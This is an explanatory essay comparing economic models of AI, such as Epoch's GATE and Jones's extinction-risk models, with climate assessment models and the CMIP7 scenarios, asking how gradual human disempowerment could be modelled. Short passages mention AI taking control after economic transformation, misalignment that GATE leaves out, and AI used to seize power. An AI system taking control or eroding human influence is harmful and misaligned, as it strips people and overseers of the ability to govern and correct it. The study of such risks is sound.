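GATE also makes chips more expensive when the stock is expanded quickly, because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, each chip costs 1.3 times the usual price when adding 10 per cent to the world's stock in a year, 3.75 times when adding 50 per cent, and ten times when doubling it. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year. In the very long run, waste heat limits the total stock.

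### From computing power to automated work

GATE arranges all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest, and AI masters them in that order. With the default settings, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ X − 30.6) / 5.9

X is the effective compute behind the most capable AI system. The share stays at 10 per cent until X reaches 10^30.6, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in X until it reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5.

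The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Developers can partly make up for smaller training runs by letting a system work longer on each problem, much as a chess program plays better when it searches deeper. In GATE, using 100 times as much computing on a problem has the same effect as ten times as much training, and the most this can substitute for is about 300 times as much training. Even at that limit, training runs have to become about 230 times larger before AI can do more than it could at the start.

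The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can set the figure anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range. Nobody has measured how much of an economy's work AI can do at each level of computing, and this formula is the weakest part of GATE.

The model also needs to know how much work AI does on each task it has mastered. It measures this in "digital workers":

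digital workers on a task = computing spent on running AI for the task / computing needed to replace one worker

Replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The low figure comes from early programs that read printed characters, and the high figure comes from an estimate of how much computing the brain does. The 10^28 operations a year available at the start would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest.

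### From work to output, and back to investment

GATE's production equation is close to the one in DICE:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, A is productivity and K is capital. W replaces population and stands for all the work done by people and digital workers together:

W = (average over all tasks of w^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65)

Here w is the number of workers, human and digital, on one task. The negative exponent means that extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little work on another. A hospital with unlimited AI for its paperwork still can't treat more patients than its nurses can care for. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect.

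Suppose unlimited digital workers did half of all tasks. If the people they replaced stopped working, output would double with the same machines and buildings. If those people all moved to the remaining tasks, output would roughly triple. Users can choose either extreme, but nothing in between.

The economy then divides its output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. In GATE a social planner makes the division. This is an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and wants people to be as well off as possible. Consumption of c per person in a given year is worth

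u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

and the planner maximises the total over all years, discounted by 5 per cent a year. Eta (η), as in the discount rate, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value, and its default is 1.45. Erdil and colleagues use a planner so that they don't have to guess how AI companies will compete. A computer program starts from a guess at 160 years of decisions and adjusts them until it can find no improvement.

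A planner who knows the future and counts every benefit will invest more than real companies do, so GATE has two optional add-ons. The first reflects the fact that a company captures only part of the benefit of its research. The planner underestimates the return on research by a factor the user chooses, makes a plan and never revises it. The second adds uncertainty. The user gives the planner several possible versions of the automation formula, some of which level off below 100 per cent, and a probability for each. As AI improves, the planner drops the versions that no longer fit. The true version always reaches 100 per cent, so the planner can allow for a stall in AI progress, but the model never simulates one.

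| Input | Default | Range | Where the default comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute that automates every task | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Past spending on computing, and a study of automation |
| Exponent for how much tasks need one another | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Studies of how well capital replaces labour |
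| Yearly discount rate | 5% | 3% to 7% | Rates in use in developed countries |
| η | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | Studies of household saving |
| Research returns the planner overlooks (add-on) | 8-fold | 2-fold to 20-fold | Set by the user |

Users can also limit the size of training runs or tax chips, to imitate regulation.

### Growth of 23 per cent

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports a run with the default settings in which the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, by comparison, was a commitment of $500 billion. World output grows by 23 per cent in 2027, up from a recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Growth can exceed 20 per cent once AI can do just 30 per cent of tasks.

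Another GATE run included both add-ons and allowed no movement of workers between tasks. The planner underestimated research tenfold and assumed a 50 per cent chance that AI would stall at 30 per cent of tasks. The economy still grew 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and nobody invested close to $25 trillion in AI in 2025. With the two add-ons, the first year's investment falls from 24 to about 15 per cent of output, which is still far too high. They are not sure which assumption causes this. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), advises reading the results as a qualitative description of how AI might affect the economy.

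Potlogea and Ho nevertheless think that the results should shift the views of economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years. They point out that sceptics criticise GATE for leaving out robots and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers complain that the model lets AI speed up its own development much less than they expect. But a model can have errors in both directions and still be far off, as the 2025 investment figure was. The more useful finding is that the model still produced fast growth with most of the obstacles they added, which is informative about standard growth theory, in which workers are scarce and AI makes them plentiful.

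Erdil and colleagues list many other omissions. In GATE, AI makes no discoveries outside its own field, so productivity A never changes, which probably makes growth too slow. Developers never run short of training data, and no new kinds of job appear. The model also leaves out delays that extra chips can't remove, which very large training runs may suffer because chips have to wait for one another's results. It has no companies, prices or wages. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI still listed calibrating the model with real-world data as something to do.

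### GATE beside DICE

| Part of the model | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What economic activity adds | Carbon dioxide | Chips and research |
| What builds up | Carbon in the air | Effective compute |
| What that changes | Temperature | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Effect on output | Reduces it | Raises it |
| What policy can do | Cut emissions | Limit training runs, tax chips, subsidise research |
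| What the planner values | Consumption | Consumption |

Whether effective compute behaves like carbon dioxide is a separate question. The main difference, shown in the fourth row, is that growth in DICE causes damage that slows growth, while growth in GATE leads to more growth and AI does no harm. Digital workers in GATE always do what people want, so there is no misalignment. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone uses AI to seize power or that people lose influence over the state.

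GATE therefore can't be used to justify slowing AI down for safety. In the basic version, the planner already chooses the highest-value path, so a limit on training runs can only leave people worse off or make no difference. The same would be true of any planner who values only consumption and faces no harm from AI. Likewise, setting the damage function in DICE to zero would make the best carbon price zero, whatever happened to the climate. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge this gap, writing that the case for more investment needs to be weighed against AI's harms to others.

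Modeling the economy with a planner also leaves out the people whom *Gradual Disempowerment* is about. GATE has one representative household, so everyone consumes the same amount, including a driver who loses a job to AI and someone who owns a chip factory. The model therefore can't represent a government neglecting some of its citizens. It also has no companies, so it can't represent one growing powerful enough to shape laws.

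### Growth against the risk of extinction

Some economists do include catastrophe in their models. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

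One more year of AI is worthwhile if the gain, a permanent 10 per cent rise in consumption, is larger than the expected loss. American officials value a life at around $10 million, from which Jones calculates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life therefore amounts to an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so society should continue. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

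How soon that happens depends on η. Let c be consumption per person, with today's level as 1. If η is 1, the satisfaction from a year of life is 6 + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. A year of life is also worth 6 + ln c years of consumption, which reaches 10 when c is about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the risk adds up to 33 per cent. If η is 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich, and always below 7. A year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. Society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 per cent. If η is 3, it accepts a total risk of 2 per cent.

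So changing one assumption about the value of extra consumption lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from one in three to one in fifty. GATE's default η of 1.45, put into Jones's formula, gives about 8 per cent. In the dispute over climate discounting, Stern used an η of 1 and Nordhaus an η of 2. A low η leads to more caution about climate change, because losses to descendants who will probably be richer still count for a lot, but to less caution about AI, because the great wealth AI may bring also counts for a lot.

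The result depends just as much on the yearly risk. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, more than the gain, and society never starts using AI at any of these values of η. Jones admits that his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up", the same words Pindyck used of damage functions. His second model avoids this problem by calculating the highest one-off risk worth taking.

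| η | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the satisfaction people get from wealth has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years of life, and additional years don't lose value the way additional dollars do.

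Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With an η of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when society discounts the future less, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Jones gives a simple example to explain this. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve that. Many people would reject this conclusion. The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree.

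He also leaves out spending on safety, which he covers in a later chapter. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the spending works. In most of the cases he tries, at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's March 2025 draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

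*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares scenarios for the period after AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. More of them end in catastrophe than in abundance. In some, the catastrophe comes well after AI has taken control. Even in scenarios where AI puts human wellbeing first, large parts of the population may lose out. The model takes growth as given, so it can't be used to determine how fast an economy ought to grow.

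GATE models in detail how AI spreads through an economy but includes no harm from it. Jones's models include the risk of extinction, but he sets that risk himself instead of deriving it from the economy. A researcher could connect the two by letting the yearly risk rise with the share of tasks that AI can do. The combined model would still include no harm except extinction, so a society in which everyone is alive and rich but nobody has any say in how it is run would count as a complete success.

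### What a structural-risk module would need

To represent structural risk, a model of this kind would need at least one variable for human influence, equations linking that variable to automation, and data to estimate the equations' parameters.

The obvious variable is wages' share of income, since *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that firms and states serve people largely because they need their labour. GATE does not include wages, but they can be derived from its production equation if each worker earns the value of what they add. Wages start at 65 per cent of output. The next table shows how that share changes, depending on the number of digital workers on each automated task for every person on each remaining task.

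| Tasks automated | 10 digital workers per person | 1,000 digital workers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 64% |
| 90% | 22% | 59% |
| 100% | 6% | less than 0.1% |

When digital workers are very plentiful, the tasks they do become cheap, and most of the money goes to people who do the tasks that AI can't. The wage share therefore hardly changes until AI can do the last few tasks, then collapses. Watching the wage share would give almost no warning of gradual disempowerment. This result depends on the exponent of −0.65, which Erdil and colleagues took from studies of how well capital replaces labour. Those studies are weak evidence of how well one kind of worker replaces another.

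A model would therefore need more than one variable, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, the number of people that police forces and armies need, and the share of voters who live on state payments. Statistical offices publish some of these figures. The figures measure how much a state depends on its people, which is only indirect evidence of how much influence the people have. Political scientists have experts score countries on how democratic they are, but a country could keep holding free elections for years after its government stopped needing its citizens.

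The equations are harder to write, especially the missing one that would relate a fall in the wage-funded share of revenue to a loss of influence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws causal chains for six kinds of AI risk. The chain for gradual loss of control starts with AI systems that have general abilities, passes through the replacement of human labour and ends with people losing their autonomy. In the flowchart, displaced workers can no longer afford basic necessities, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people may lose influence while they are getting richer. Chin gives no probabilities, so the chain only lists the equations that someone would have to write. Chin also argues that because nearly everyone wants AI with general abilities, any protection has to come later in the chain, in how societies use AI and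 support people.

Engineers have experience quantifying chains like this. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios that run from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They find that AI developers rarely do both. Most publish scores for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but these scores are inputs to a risk model and don't show who would use the ability, against whom or with what result. Most of the scenarios researchers have published cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

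Touzet and colleagues also warn that many estimates neglect dependence between events. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but may do so one time in ten if the same cause disables both. This problem is extreme in structural risk, where, Kulveit and colleagues argue, companies that gain economic power use it to weaken the political safeguards.

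Probabilistic risk assessment is the best-established method of this kind. Engineers developed it during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core and how likely each sequence is. They break the plant into parts such as pumps, valves and generators, and combine the parts' failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this doesn't transfer directly to AI, because nobody can break a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and the system may behave in new ways in new settings. In their version, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A spreadsheet tool combines the results into a report card.

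Broad bands would suit structural risk, where a precise figure would mean little. But the assessment starts from one AI system and follows the harm it could do, including effects that spread through society. Gradual disempowerment comes from the combined effects of thousands of systems, none of which has to fail, so an assessor could rate every one of them favorably and still miss it.

### Whether to invent a damage function

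Suppose a modeller wrote the missing equation anyway. The earlier tax example can show what would happen. AI raised output from 100 to 150 units, and the share of government revenue that came from wages fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Let influence be 1 at the start and change with that share:

influence = (wage-funded share / its starting value)^k

The exponent k measures how strongly influence responds. Suppose also that wellbeing equals consumption multiplied by influence, and that consumption rises by half, in line with output. If k is 0.5, influence falls to 0.75 and people are 13 per cent better off. If k is 1, influence falls to 0.57 and they are 15 per cent worse off. If k is 2, they are 52 per cent worse off. The true value of k is unknown, and both equations are invented.

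Pindyck raised this objection against climate models, and it is stronger here because the modeller would be guessing both the curve and how to measure influence. Someone who already believes in gradual disempowerment could also easily choose a k that confirms it. When Potlogea and Ho added obstacles to slow GATE down, they similarly worried that they were forcing it to produce the answer they wanted.

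The best argument for building the module is that leaving the equation out of GATE is the same as setting k to zero, which assumes that influence never falls or that nobody minds if it does. Few people would defend that as a best estimate. As with emissions, any government decision about AI and work will imply some value for influence anyway.

A modeller can also learn something without knowing k. In the tax example, people are better off if k is below about 0.71 and worse off if it is above. It is easier to judge whether k is above 0.71 than to estimate its value, and evidence from rentier states might help. Jones used the same approach when he calculated the highest acceptable risk instead of guessing the actual one. His most useful finding, that η matters a great deal, holds even though he invented the yearly risks.

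Process-based IAMs avoid the damage function by starting from a climate target and looking for the cheapest way to meet it, so they need no estimate of what warming costs. A GATE-like model could start from a minimum level of human influence and calculate how much growth people would give up to keep it. This would replace a guess about values with a political choice of target, which suits those who think self-government shouldn't have a price.

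The target would still need a good measure of influence. If the rule were that taxes on wages must supply at least 69 per cent of revenue, the government in the example could comply without giving up any growth by raising the tax on wages from 30 to 53 per cent and cutting the tax on profits from 20 to 10 per cent. Workers would be poorer and the owners of AI richer, but in the model people would have kept all their influence.

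## How shared scenarios connect separate research groups

Researchers building a single model have to agree on every link in the chain, including links that nobody can measure, such as the effect of automation on political influence. Shared scenarios require much less agreement, since each group can study the same few futures with its own methods. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines scenarios, which are not forecasts, as plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop, each based on a coherent set of assumptions.

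### The old queue

The IPCC commissioned the early sets of scenarios itself. Its 1992 set, IS92, varied economic growth, population and technology. A larger set followed in 2000 in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). It started from four storylines about different kinds of world, which several modelling teams turned into 40 numerical scenarios. Neither set included any policy to limit climate change, so neither could show what it would take to keep warming to 2°C.

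In *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010), Moss, Edmonds and colleagues described a further problem with the order of work. IAM teams produced the emissions scenarios, climate modellers used them to project temperature and rainfall, and impact researchers then used those projections to study crops, rivers and disease. Because each group had to wait for the one before, the findings on impacts in the IPCC's 2001 report were still based on the older IS92 scenarios, even though SRES had already been published. In 2007 impact researchers were using a mixture of both.

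### Starting in the middle

Climate researchers changed the order of scenario development after meetings in 2006 and 2007. They also took the work over from the IPCC, partly to escape its timetable. They began in the middle, with radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance), rather than starting with population and ending with floods. They chose four levels for 2100, of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre, and IAM teams supplied a path of emissions and concentrations leading to each. These paths are the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Climate modellers could start running them at once, while economists and other social scientists worked out what kinds of society would lead to each level.

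The split is possible because very different societies can cause the same forcing. Twelve billion people who each emit 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year produce 36 billion tonnes in total, the same as 8 billion people who each emit 4.5 tonnes. Carbon dioxide also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so climate modellers don't need to know which country it came from. Soot, sulphur and changes in land use have local effects, but van Vuuren and colleagues note that climate models don't yet agree on what those effects are. Climate modellers can therefore get nearly everything they need from the social sciences in a single number, the forcing level.

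The social half is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines with figures for population, income and other trends. In SSP1 the world turns towards sustainability, and in SSP2 it carries on much as before. SSP3 is shaped by nationalism and regional conflict, SSP4 by growing inequality, and SSP5 by fast growth with heavy use of fossil fuels. The designers chose the five to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. They left out new climate policies and damage from climate change so that other researchers could add these.

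A full scenario combines an SSP with a forcing level. SSP2-4.5, for example, is the middle storyline with enough climate policy to end at 4.5 watts per square metre. An impact researcher can keep the climate the same and change the society. If the same heatwave would kill 5 people per 100,000 in the wealthy cities of SSP1 and 20 per 100,000 in the poorer cities of SSP3 (invented figures), then the difference between the societies accounts for 15 of those 20 deaths.

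In DICE, warming reduces output, which reduces emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask IAM teams to leave out this feedback, mainly because impact researchers will add the damage later and would otherwise count it twice. They accept the drawback that their high-emission scenario is plausible only if climate change is assumed to do no harm. Under DICE's damage function, the omitted loss would be about 4 per cent of output at 3.3°C of warming, and some newer estimates are far higher.

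The new order of work saved less time than its designers hoped. The main papers on the SSPs appeared in 2017, six years after those on the RCPs. In the sixth round of climate-model comparison, five years passed between the IAM work in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020, by which time the first years of the scenarios had already passed. Impact researchers had to start even later, so Working Group II could make only limited use of the results in the IPCC's sixth assessment.

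### From a storyline to a temperature

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments, is now in its seventh round, CMIP7. The Medium scenario in CMIP7 is an example of how researchers turn a storyline into a projected temperature.

In the SSP2 storyline, social and economic trends broadly continue. Demographers and economists turn this storyline into numbers. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that in the latest update, world population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080. Across the SSPs, income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25 per cent lower than in the original versions.

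An IAM team then works out the emissions. For energy, the sum has four parts:

emissions = people × income per person × energy per dollar × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

If 10 billion people each earn $30,000 a year, use 3 megajoules of energy per dollar and emit 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide per thousand megajoules, they emit 36 billion tonnes a year. If income is 20 per cent lower and nothing else changes, they emit about 29 billion. The SSP supplies population and income, for which the numbers here are only illustrative, and the IAM has to supply energy use per dollar and emissions per unit of energy.

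Researchers produce emissions paths with process-based integrated assessment models, which typically split the world into a dozen or more regions and move forward in steps of about ten years. In each region, the model compares the available technologies by cost. Suppose a region needs a new power station. Coal costs $70 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while solar panels with batteries cost $85. Without climate policy, the region builds the coal plant. With a carbon price above about $17 a tonne, it builds the solar plant instead. The choice affects emissions for decades, because power stations last that long. The model combines millions of such comparisons, along with similar ones for land, into a path of emissions.

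The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments had put in place by 2025 and leaves out pledges not backed by law. Several IAM teams calculated their own version, and the organisers chose one as the "marker" for climate modellers to run. The Medium marker comes from the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's IMAGE model. The teams then adjusted the figures to match actual emissions in 2023.

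The marker goes to Earth system models, the largest climate models, which also simulate the carbon cycle. Until now the organisers prescribed the carbon dioxide concentration for the groups running these models. In CMIP7 most groups will receive emissions and calculate the concentration themselves, so their results will reflect uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb. This change also means climate modellers once again depend on the IAM teams finishing first.

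The large models had only begun their runs in 2026, so Hausfather used 841 versions of a small climate model, FaIR, all of which fit past warming and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. In the Medium scenario the world passes 2°C around 2050 and reaches 2.9°C in 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C. That range covers only uncertainty in how the climate responds. It doesn't account for people having fewer children than the demographers expect, or batteries getting cheaper than IMAGE's developers assumed.

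Impact researchers receive the results last, as maps of temperature and rainfall, together with maps of population and land use. Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that these researchers will again have little time before the IPCC's next report.

### The end of RCP8.5

CMIP7 has seven scenarios: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. Their names now refer to emissions paths instead of forcing. The organisers also dropped the "baseline" scenarios, which had no climate policy. The range is much narrower than in the previous set, as Hausfather's comparison shows.

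| Scenario | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous highest (SSP5-8.5) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| New highest (High) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Previous lowest (SSP1-1.9) | 110 | 1.5°C |
| New lowest (Very Low) | 310 | 1.6°C |

SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5, the highest of the four original pathways. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions on that scale implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than in the scenario. The low end of the range has moved up because emissions did not start falling in 2020. They write that some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

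In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* calls this false. The change came from the scenario researchers, not the IPCC, and as van Vuuren told The New Republic, "These scenarios are not prediction machines." But there is also a serious argument, which began well before 2026, about how scientists used RCP8.5.

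In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that RCP8.5 was designed to represent the high end of scenarios without climate policy, around the 90th percentile. In the scenario, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this. Yet many scientists presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

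Researchers also had practical reasons to use RCP8.5. Many climate groups run the same model dozens of times to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from random weather variation. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) notes that many of these large sets of runs exist only for the highest scenario, so impact researchers who wanted to use them had no other scenario to choose. Stronger warming also gives a clearer signal, particularly for extreme heat. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) criticises the IPCC and others for having treated the scenario as business as usual, and points out that the IPCC's own 2021 report rated the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

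Defenders of the high scenarios reply that emissions alone don't determine the damage. A May 2026 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate pointed out that lower emissions could do the same damage if the climate proved more sensitive or natural sinks weakened. Ice-sheet researchers used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to mark the range of possibilities. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new High scenario. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 60 per cent in that scenario and 25 per cent in the Medium one. A study of what a 4°C world would do to an ice sheet is therefore still useful, but not if it presented that world as the expected outcome in the 2080s.

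It is harder to establish how much of the drop is real progress. The Medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster compare the Medium scenario with the average of the scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5°C, and attribute about 0.7°C of the drop to policy and technology. They admit that nobody can know where the world was heading.

The misreading shows a weakness in sharing only a single number. A climate modeller could use "8.5" for years without seeing the coal assumptions behind it. Van Vuuren and colleagues have given the new scenarios clearer names, but they still decline to give probabilities, because the methods for estimating them depend on judgements that researchers don't share. They do specify that the High scenario should be as high as plausible, and they expect researchers to regard it as less likely than the middle scenarios.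 That is more guidance than users of RCP8.5 seem to have absorbed, but a hurried user could still pick High as the default.

### Carbon removal as a loan

In the low scenarios, people remove carbon dioxide from the air by planting forests, burning crops for energy and burying the emissions, or filtering the air with machines. In 2016 the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *Science* that relying on these methods was a gamble, because people who expected future removals could put off cutting emissions.

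Discounting helps explain why cost-minimising models include so much carbon removal. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions today costs $100, while removing one in 55 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future $300 is worth about $20 now, so later removal is cheaper. At 1 per cent it is worth about $174, so cutting emissions today is cheaper. The two options cost the same at about 2 per cent. Setting a temperature target for 2100, instead of a limit on peak warming, also allows the modelled temperature to overshoot the target and then fall.

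Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, confirm that many scenarios for 1.5 or 2°C combine slow early emissions cuts with heavy carbon dioxide removal later. If removal then fails, people who had no part in the decision will live with the extra warming. Land for energy crops may also compete with food, water and wildlife.

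Even the new scenarios include very large amounts of carbon removal. By 2150 people have removed 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the Very Low scenario and 2,360 billion in Low-to-Negative. Hausfather compares the larger figure to reversing sixty years of today's emissions. In Low-to-Negative, machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air remove about 16 billion tonnes a year by 2100, roughly 40 per cent of what the world emits now. About 1,750 billion tonnes go underground in that scenario, which exceeds the prudent limit of 1,460 billion proposed in one recent study. The other six scenarios stay within that limit, but even the Low scenario needs a storage industry that handles more carbon dioxide, by weight, than the oil industry handles oil.

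The modellers have partly answered this criticism. They designed the Very Low scenario to keep overshoot as small as plausible and considered how fast removal could realistically grow. Many people now also think the temperature goals require both removal and rapid cuts, since emissions have not fallen. It is much harder to show that the scenarios caused governments to delay. Governments had many other reasons for weak policies, and nobody can observe a world in which modellers published no removal scenarios. The better-supported criticism is that the discount rate made removal promised for the distant future look cheap, and few readers of the results knew that.

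### Whose income grows

In 2024 Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined 556 scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In every scenario, income per person in 2050 was still below the world average in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia, which together hold 60 per cent of the world's people. They concluded that the scenarios preserve the inequality between rich and poor countries, and linked this to the small number of modelling teams from poorer countries.

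Part of the result would be hard to avoid in any forecast, because a region with a quarter of average income has to grow 4.7 percentage points faster than the world every year for thirty years to reach the average. Pachauri and colleagues even find that SSP2 may be too optimistic, since its income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years. But the scenarios also serve as advice on who should cut emissions, and the criticism of that use is stronger. A model that minimizes global cost will often put the early cuts in poorer countries, where building a clean power station is cheaper than replacing a working coal plant in a rich one. A government official could easily read that result as a recommendation that poor countries make the effort.

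Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that climate models respond to total global emissions, so the CMIP7 scenarios don't need to settle what is fair. They urge other researchers to combine the climate results with fairer social pathways. This answer is reasonable for a physicist who needs only the total, but less satisfactory for the IPCC's Working Group III, whose readers care where the cuts fall.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and long-standing critic of how climate researchers use high-emission scenarios, estimates in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that perhaps two hundred people in about fifteen institutions develop climate scenarios. He counted 64 people who had written the CMIP7 scenario paper or created its dataset, and found that 21 of them had also co-authored at least one of the papers that founded the RCPs and SSPs. Sixteen of the dataset's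 29 creators work at IIASA or the Potsdam Institute (PIK). Of the 36 institutions involved, 15 are in Europe, six in the United States, two in India, two in Africa and one in China.

He also objects that there is no public charter and no published procedure for choosing members, although central banks and national governments rely on the results. American and European committees that advise on medicines or food additives have to publish far more about themselves.

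However, two-thirds of the 64 had not written any of the founding papers, and people who build large models for a living will naturally appear in successive sets. Pielke also writes that the public had no chance to comment on the proposed scenarios, but Van Vuuren and colleagues describe several rounds of review, including public ones, and an advisory group of about 80 people from different parts of the world. The modellers do agree with his main point. Pachauri and colleagues, most of whom work in or near the modelling groups, write that these groups are still mainly in Europe, North America and Japan.

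Some changes in the proposed research agenda, such as publishing the value judgements behind each scenario and including climate damage from the start, fit into existing models. Others need new storylines, such as worlds in which incomes converge faster, everyone has enough energy for a decent life, or wealthy countries' economies stop growing. The agenda would also give people outside the modelling groups, including those in poorer regions, a role in designing the scenarios, not just commenting on them.

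*The challenge with climate-energy-economy models in constructing fair and equitable climate futures*, by Nikas, Sampedro and colleagues, explains why good intentions aren't enough to build fair climate scenarios. Most integrated assessment models (IAMs) still use one representative household for a whole region, and combine very different poor countries into a single region. Researchers can't calculate a fair outcome for people the model doesn't distinguish. The paper suggests linking IAMs to models that represent individual households.

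The European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change has already used scenarios in the way the agenda recommends. It looked at many IAM scenarios when considering a target for 2040, then recommended cutting emissions by 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels. It chose a cut above the middle of the range because Europe has emitted so much in the past. The board stated this ethical reason openly, so that anyone who disagreed with it could still use the scenarios.

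### AI scenarios today

Researchers have written many scenarios about AI, but mostly to answer their own questions. Three recent sets show how different the results can be.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built their scenarios around a model of work in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, arrives after twenty years in one scenario and five in another. In a third, some work always remains too complex for machines. Wages can keep rising forever in the third scenario but eventually collapse in the other two, even though output grows quickly. Economists can change the assumptions and recalculate, as with GATE. However, the model includes no government that might need its citizens less as wages fall, and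 no AI system that does anything except its work.

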